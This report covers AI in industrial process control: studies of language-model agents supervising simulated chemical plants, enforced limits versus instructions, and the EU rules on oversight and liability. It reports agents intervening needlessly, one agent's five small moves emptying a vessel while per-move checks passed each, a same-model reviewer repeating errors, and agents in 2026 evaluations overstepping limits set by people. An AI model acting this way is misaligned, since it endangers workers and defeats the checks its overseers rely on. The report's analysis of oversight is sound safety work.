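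A person reviewing decisions one at a time would not notice a forecast bias of half a point, but software can easily find it by comparing each forecast with what happened. A day contains 48 half-hour forecasts. If their errors are independent, the average error without a bias should usually be within about 0.15 points of zero, so a bias of half a point would be clear by the end of the first day.

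Retraining the AI on recent data can correct the drift, but it also gives the plant a different controller. The new model may handle the worn valve better and surges worse. This risk is greater if the old model worked well, because the recent data will then contain few high levels. The training data should therefore also include older upsets. Approval also takes time, and a company that retrains every month cannot finish a 35-day trial like the one at Yokkaichi before the next version is ready.

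A company can check a retrained model by giving it and the old model the same 10,000 recorded situations, including past upsets, and showing engineers only the cases where the two models' requests differ markedly. An engineer can study 25 such cases in about two hours, but if there are 5,000, the company should treat the model as new and take it back through replay, shadow running and advisory mode. If the company retrains all 20 controllers monthly, it will face one of these reviews almost every working day.

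### Agents built on language models

Most of the AI systems described so far each control one process. Researchers are now testing agents built on language models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained mainly on text. Such an agent can read alarms and manuals, name a likely fault and issue commands through other software. That could help when several alarms sound at once and nobody knows why.

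Early experiments were small. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used slow-responding laboratory equipment, and its only continuous control task was to track a single setpoint. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a test in which a language model failed to regulate a process directly. When the model only adjusted an ordinary controller's tuning, it improved performance in normal conditions but made irregular changes while a measurement was drifting.

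In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put a language model above the ordinary control loops of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark. The model could change nine setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, start one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move valves. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, simulated the next six hours.

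Alhazmi tested four configurations, using three families of models. Each configuration ran in 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise, for 156 runs in all. In five of the scenarios, the right response was to do nothing.

| Supervisor | Emergency shutdowns | Runs with needless action | Correct final diagnosis | Mean output, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic control only | 15 of 39 | 0 of 15 | – | 754 |
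| None, full advanced control | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 39 | 961 |
| Language models | 3 of 156 | 40 of 60 | 93 of 156 | 987 to 1,058 |

The language models prevented most of the shutdowns that occurred under basic control, but so did nine simple rules. The models were much better than the rules at identifying the fault. This suggests that, for now, they may be more useful for advising on what has gone wrong than for supervising the plant with authority to act. The comparison with conventional advanced control put the models at a disadvantage because that control had been tuned for this plant. But the models also had an advantage, because the simulations that they and the checking software relied on started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance, which would not be possible with a real plant.

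In one of the three shutdowns, the plant would have recovered by itself. The model diagnosed a fault with several causes and made five changes between hours 4 and 9.6. Together they set off a slow swing that emptied a vessel at hour 16.5. The checks passed every move because they looked at each one separately and only six hours ahead. (Alhazmi contradicts himself about another of the shutdowns, saying in one place that the checks rejected nothing and in another that they vetoed two proposals.)

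*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested different ways of checking an agent's commands in a simulated acetone plant with 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Four small language models then handled the faults under five kinds of checking. One model did a second set of 20 runs per check, bringing the total to 500 runs.

In the main comparison, three of the models cut the stops to between five and eight, and checking made little difference. The fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, caused 13 stops when its proposals weren't checked. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure cut this to seven, although the extra structure may have helped the model as much as the rules did. When a second call to the same model judged each proposal, there were 15 stops. A language model that reviews work by the same model may repeat the original mistake, so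 a company shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Some agents made matters worse by treating the symptom. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. In four other scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and the right response was to call for help because no single permitted action could have kept the plant within its safe range.

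Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once and paused the simulated plant while the agent worked. The slowest combination averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision. Without the pause, a decision that slow would have come almost too late to help with the failure of one pump, which stopped the plant in about seven minutes. None of the models in either study is among the strongest now available, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the best agents would perform.

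### Instructions and enforced limits

Alhazmi's models had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and a forecast of what would happen if they did, but they still intervened in two-thirds of the runs where no action was needed. No model moved a valve, because the software had no command for it.

An instruction is part of the text that a language model processes, like alarms and manuals. It makes some responses more likely but blocks none. An agent that obeys an instruction in 99.9 per cent of its decisions, and makes 5,760 decisions a day, will break the instruction about six times a day. A clamp in the local controller stops all of those requests if it works and is set to the right value. In evaluations during 2026, capable AI agents overstepped limits people had set, which is another reason to put the important limits outside the agent.

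Honeywell takes a similar position. TeckNexus' *Where Industrial AI Agents Should Be Allowed to Act Alone*, summarising a BizTech Magazine profile, reports Honeywell's view that agents should carry out approved workflows only within deterministic engineering and safety constraints. These are fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same request. Honeywell suggests starting with tasks such as handling sensor faults, routine start-ups and shutdowns, shift handovers and logbook entries. People keep ambiguous, safety-critical or new decisions, along with regulatory matters.

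TeckNexus concludes that the dividing line is ambiguity rather than difficulty. But a situation can look clear and still be ambiguous. A faulty sensor has a known remedy, but someone must first establish that the sensor is at fault. In the acetone plant, a sensor that read too low produced early symptoms like those of a blocked vent, and automatic diagnosis often confused such faults. Honeywell's own pilot at Borouge, where an agent corrected abnormal situations, also seems to go beyond this list.

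Some researchers put the fixed rules between the agent and the plant. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), software checks each recovery plan against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process, and a safety fallback takes over if no plan passes. Such rules block only what people wrote them to block. In a separate test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the rules blocked a deliberately misbehaving agent in 12 of 20 cases.

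People can also make restraint an enforced limit. Alhazmi proposes blocking any action by the agent when the forecast shows that the plant will stay within its limits and meet its targets without that action. But in a small pilot with one model, the share of time that the agent ran the plant without handing over to a person fell from 100 to about 41 per cent under a cautious version of this rule.

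### How far people should step back

ACHEMA expects people to keep moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", while remaining responsible for the goals, limits and exceptions. At Hawiyah, near Fadhili, the long-term plan is for an AI system to move from supporting decisions to carrying them out. ACHEMA calls doing nothing the riskiest course, arguing that plants that don't get smarter will lose business to those that do, but losing business doesn't necessarily make a plant less safe.

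Others want people to keep making decisions that have grave consequences. In *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, a Newsweek opinion piece, Holmes (2026) would have AI gather the information and a qualified person remain responsible for consequential choices. Sharma and Pursiainen divide the work by task. AI could balance an electricity grid alone, because people are too slow to act within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person would supervise the AI. When restoring service after a network failure, the AI would need approval before each high-consequence step. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. Their main reason is that AI learns from past data, while the worst crises are unlike anything in that data. They admit that stress and overload also damage human judgment at such moments.

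The review load is a weak argument against this second view, because serious decisions are usually rare. If five of the 5,760 daily decisions could cause serious harm, a person could spend half an hour on each and finish in two and a half hours. When there is no time for this review, a person's approval can't prevent harm, and the automatic safety system has to act. Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are serious, hard to reverse and slow enough to give a person time to think, such as restarting a unit or widening an AI's limits. Bosch and colleagues likewise reject the idea that more autonomy is always better. They propose matching an AI's authority to the company's ability to check and contain it, but they have not yet tested this.

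A harder problem is that a series of minor decisions can have grave consequences. The agent emptied Alhazmi's vessel in five moves, each too minor for any rule based on importance to refer it to a person. A rule that counted the moves might have brought someone in. If the agent had needed approval after its third change in a shift, someone would have had hours to ask why it was acting at all.

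## What laws and standards require

In most of the cases so far, companies decided how to limit, test and supervise an AI system. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will govern some of these decisions for machines sold in Europe. It replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for every moving machine.

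Machinery here means, roughly, a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application. Presses and robots qualify, as do the pumps on a distillation column, but the column itself doesn't. Mobile offshore units, including drilling rigs such as Deepsea Bollsta, are exempt, along with the machinery on board. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

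### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer must design them so that:

1. The machine does nothing beyond its defined task and movement space.
2. Software that performs a safety function can record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for a year.
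3. People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first requirement sets a legal boundary, but only for the task and the space. A broader clause covers the other safety limits, which the manufacturer sets in its risk assessment. Under this clause, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A system at level 5 on the scale described earlier may work within fluctuating boundaries. The clause forbids this for limits that matter to safety, but an AI may still shift others, such as a production target.

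The second requirement is limited in who can see the record and what it covers. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Under the new rules there should be a record, but only to show a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for requesting it. The clause gives the driver and the safety representative no access. It also covers only safety software, so an AI that steers the forklift into a bad position before the brake is needed may leave no record.

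The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines these rules cover. The term might include any model that learned from data, or only one that keeps learning after the sale. On the narrower reading, the rules wouldn't cover a model that staff replace once a year with a newly tested version. The European Commission's official guide may settle this. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports that draft chapters dated 18 October 2026 are available and that the Commission planned to publish the guide by the end of the year.

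The definition also determines who checks the AI. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Two of them cover machine learning: self-evolving safety components, and machines with built-in self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), in the second case the assessor has to examine only the built-in system, not the whole machine. This keeps the assessment manageable, but an AI that works well by itself can still fail because of a badly placed camera or worn brakes, and it is largely up to the manufacturer to check that the AI and the rest of the machine work together.

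Several industry associations tried to delay the outside assessments. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) warned that people might interpret the new provisions differently. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed the request and says the associations wanted at least 24 months after the official guide had covered the topic. Finishing the guide is the remedy for manufacturers' reasonable complaint that they must prepare for an assessment whose scope nobody has defined. A delay would have let manufacturers alone judge software that decides whether a person is in the way. When the EU amended the regulation in July 2026, it kept the January 2027 date.

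Some of the general requirements matter just as much for supervision, and they don't depend on the meaning of "self-evolving". Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Manufacturers must also take ergonomic principles into account, including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that relies on someone watching a quiet display for a whole shift is hard to reconcile with that principle.

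### Supervising a mobile machine

The Machinery Regulation is more specific about machines that move around without a driver, such as warehouse robots. It calls the person responsible for watching them the supervisor, and the remote link the supervisory function. The watching need not be continuous. The rules are:

- The machine cannot operate unless the supervisory function is active.
- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention.
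- The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and nothing else.
- The machine performs its own safety functions, whatever the supervisor orders.
- It works in an enclosed and protected zone, or detects people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

These rules rely little on the supervisor's vigilance. The robot must stop for a person even if the supervisor looks away. Any other arrangement would fail the time condition described earlier, because a robot can hit someone within a second or two.

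One requirement seems badly drafted. It allows the supervisor's commands to work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting a robot, but the requirement also covers stopping it, so read literally it would disable the remote stop when a camera fails. Other clauses require that nothing impede stopping, so a sensible manufacturer will presumably apply the condition only to commands that make the machine move.

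The rules on starting would also have been relevant at the Australian mine where two driverless trucks drove off as operators were about to board. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard, so a manufacturer selling such trucks in Europe would have to prevent a restart like that one instead of relying on staff to read the lights. But the rules on supervision don't limit how many machines one person may supervise, and one person may not be able to take in a "complete and accurate view" of 20 robots.

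### When an AI system counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to AI in general and has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Industrial AI can be high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and listed safety laws cover the product and require a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include chemical plants, even dangerous ones.

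Either way, much depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined. An AI now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm Arthur Cox, writing about the Commission's earlier draft guidelines, notes that only the AI Act's definition counts for this purpose. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower and covers only components sold separately.

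For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider (the firm that supplies the AI) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
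- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14's mention of a safe state is welcome because an abrupt stop can damage an oil well. The article requires the provider to make the overseers' job possible, but gives the overseers no duties. Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the operating company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

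Nobody has to comply with either article yet. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU adopted it on 8 July 2026. The Omnibus moved the start date for the listed uses, such as gas supply, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed two deadlines and by then had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

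The delay is longer for some systems. A supplier that sells the first unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. If a company retrains an AI every month, someone will have to decide whether new training data count as a significant design change.

### What happened to machinery

The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. Until new machinery standards exist, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act.

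Ståhl and Romani, both ETUC officials, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years, and that standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They are right about the standards. But the requirements on movement space, records and correction start in January 2027, so workers will have some safeguards during those two years.

A more lasting gap concerns the factories that use the machines. The Commission must carry over the set of requirements that includes Article 14, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to make oversight possible, but nothing in the amendment obliges the factory to assign that oversight to someone competent who has the authority to stop the press. General workplace-safety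 law does require employers to train people who use work equipment, and the Machinery Regulation allows national governments to add rules that protect workers using machines. A government could use such rules to close the gap.

The amendment also softened the AI Act's rule on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

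### A press, a robot and an energy saver

The table applies both laws to four systems.

| System | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI camera that stops a press when it detects a hand | Third-party assessment if the AI is self-evolving; a year of decision data | A safety component, but the detailed requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 |
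| AI that adjusts the press's force to reduce scrap, while a conventional light curtain protects the worker | General rules for control systems, plus the special ones if the AI is self-evolving | Probably not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone |
| Mobile robot whose AI detects people | As for the camera, plus the rules on supervision | As for the camera |
| AI that saves steam on a distillation column with a separate shutdown system | A column is not a machine | Probably not high-risk |

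The first two rows could describe the same press, because the requirements depend on the job the AI does. A manufacturer who uses a conventional light curtain, rather than the AI, to detect hands avoids the third-party assessment of the AI and probably gets a safer press. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to separate control from protection, as IEC 61511 requires in process plants.

The energy saver is hard to classify. Its supplier will describe it as performance optimisation, so its classification depends on whether its failure "would endanger" health and safety. As in the vessel example, an unreliable AI can make an overflow more likely even when the shutdown works normally. If assessors consider the AI alone, its failure clearly endangers people whenever the liquid is dangerous, but if they also consider the shutdown, they may decide the danger is small enough to ignore.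 The amendment doesn't settle which approach is right, and suppliers have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

Under this wording, danger to property can make an AI a safety component, but only danger to health and safety cancels the exemption for performance optimisation. An AI whose failure could at worst overheat a data centre's servers would therefore probably be exempt.

Most of the process-plant systems in earlier sections, such as Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS, resemble the last row, so the EU's new oversight rules may not cover many of the control rooms where people already work with AI. General safety law still requires those plants to control their major hazards, whatever the cause. Pressure equipment is an exception because it stays in the part of the AI Act where the requirements apply directly. An AI that served as a safety component of a pressure vessel could come under Article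 14 from August 2028.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

In December 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to learn how AI can fail, ask whether a plant needs it for the task, set up governance and testing, keep people able to oversee it, and have failsafes for when it goes wrong. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles are not binding, but they are good advice for the energy-saving system, which EU law may not cover.

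Japan's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, which the government published in 2020 and revised in 2021, are also voluntary. They split reliability into three parts: what the plant needs from the whole system, what the AI component must therefore deliver, and which properties of the data and model would achieve that. For the vessel, the plant needs to avoid overflows, so the AI must keep its forecast errors below a set limit, and its developers need training data in which high feeds and cold, thick liquids occur together. An operating company can use this chain to set out in a contract which part each firm has to prove.

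The technical report TR 5469 (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers functional safety and AI. It distinguishes an AI that performs a safety function from an AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function protects it. The vessel is an example of the second kind. A technical report describes methods but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been developing a follow-up, TS 22440, to set them. TS 22440 would be voluntary, as is the controllability specification TS 8200, unless a law, contract or insurer made it compulsory.

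After an accident, a court or regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable care may well compare the company's conduct with published guidance, even if that guidance is voluntary. A company that ignored the guidance will have to explain why.

### Who answers for harm within the limits

A mobile robot can stay in its zone and below its speed limit and still slide into a worker on a wet floor, because the speed limit was too high for those conditions.

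The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The injured worker has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. Four parties might have to answer:

- **The machine manufacturer** is the most likely. It chose the speed limit in its risk assessment, and the robot's obedience is no defence if the limit left it less safe than people are entitled to expect.
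- **The AI supplier** can be liable as well if its software was a defective component, for example because it misjudged the braking distance.
- **The operating company** answers under national law for its own conduct, such as ignoring an instruction to keep the robot off wet floors. It can also become the manufacturer in law if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a change, physical or digital, that the original manufacturer did not plan and that adds enough risk to require certain new protective measures.
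- **The operator** will rarely have to pay compensation personally but may face discipline or, after a serious accident, prosecution.

Under the directive, another person's failure to act, such as a supervisor's failure to stop the robot, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from others. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was at fault.

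The defect could be difficult to prove because an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires the robot's decision data to be kept for only one. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses, but this helps little if the manufacturer has already lawfully deleted the data. A lawyer or safety representative should ask the company to preserve the data straight after an accident.

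Responsibility differs for the vessel because the operating company usually sets the AI's range. If its process engineer and site manager widened the range to 65 per cent and the operator then had too little warning, the company will struggle to blame the supplier. If the supplier recommended 65 per cent, responsibility is much less clear. The directive doesn't cover damage to equipment used only for business, so the contract determines who pays for a ruined column. Keeping a dated record of who proposed and approved each limit would help to settle such disputes and takes very little effort.

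### Blame and the means to act

Oversight duties can shift blame onto operators who had no real chance to prevent the harm. Once the documents name a person as the overseer, a manufacturer or manager can blame that person after an accident. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility must stay with the firms that design, make and deploy the technology, not workers.

Defenders of the law can reply that it does more than single out a person to blame. Article 26 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system have competence, authority and support, and Article 14 requires that they have suitable tools. An operating company that assigned an untrained person to oversee such a system would itself be in breach.

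The two articles cover less than they seem to. Neither applies before December 2027. The Commission does not have to carry Article 26 over for machinery, and neither article protects operators of an energy-saving system that is not classed as high-risk. The articles also don't require that operators have enough time to act, so a competent, authorised operator with a working stop button could still have five minutes for a task that takes nine.

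The Machinery Regulation gives operators a better defence where it applies, because it requires manufacturers to design for reasonably foreseeable human error. Missing one real alert among many false ones is a highly foreseeable error, so if the machine then hurts someone, investigators should examine its design first.

This does not excuse an operator who disables an alarm to get some peace, or who sees a person in the danger zone and does nothing, because that operator had the means to act. For the cases in between, a company that wants to hold an operator responsible should have to produce its own measurements of how long operators need to take over from the AI on that unit and how often its crews catch planted errors. It should also have to show whether it had told every shift that they could stop the AI without asking.
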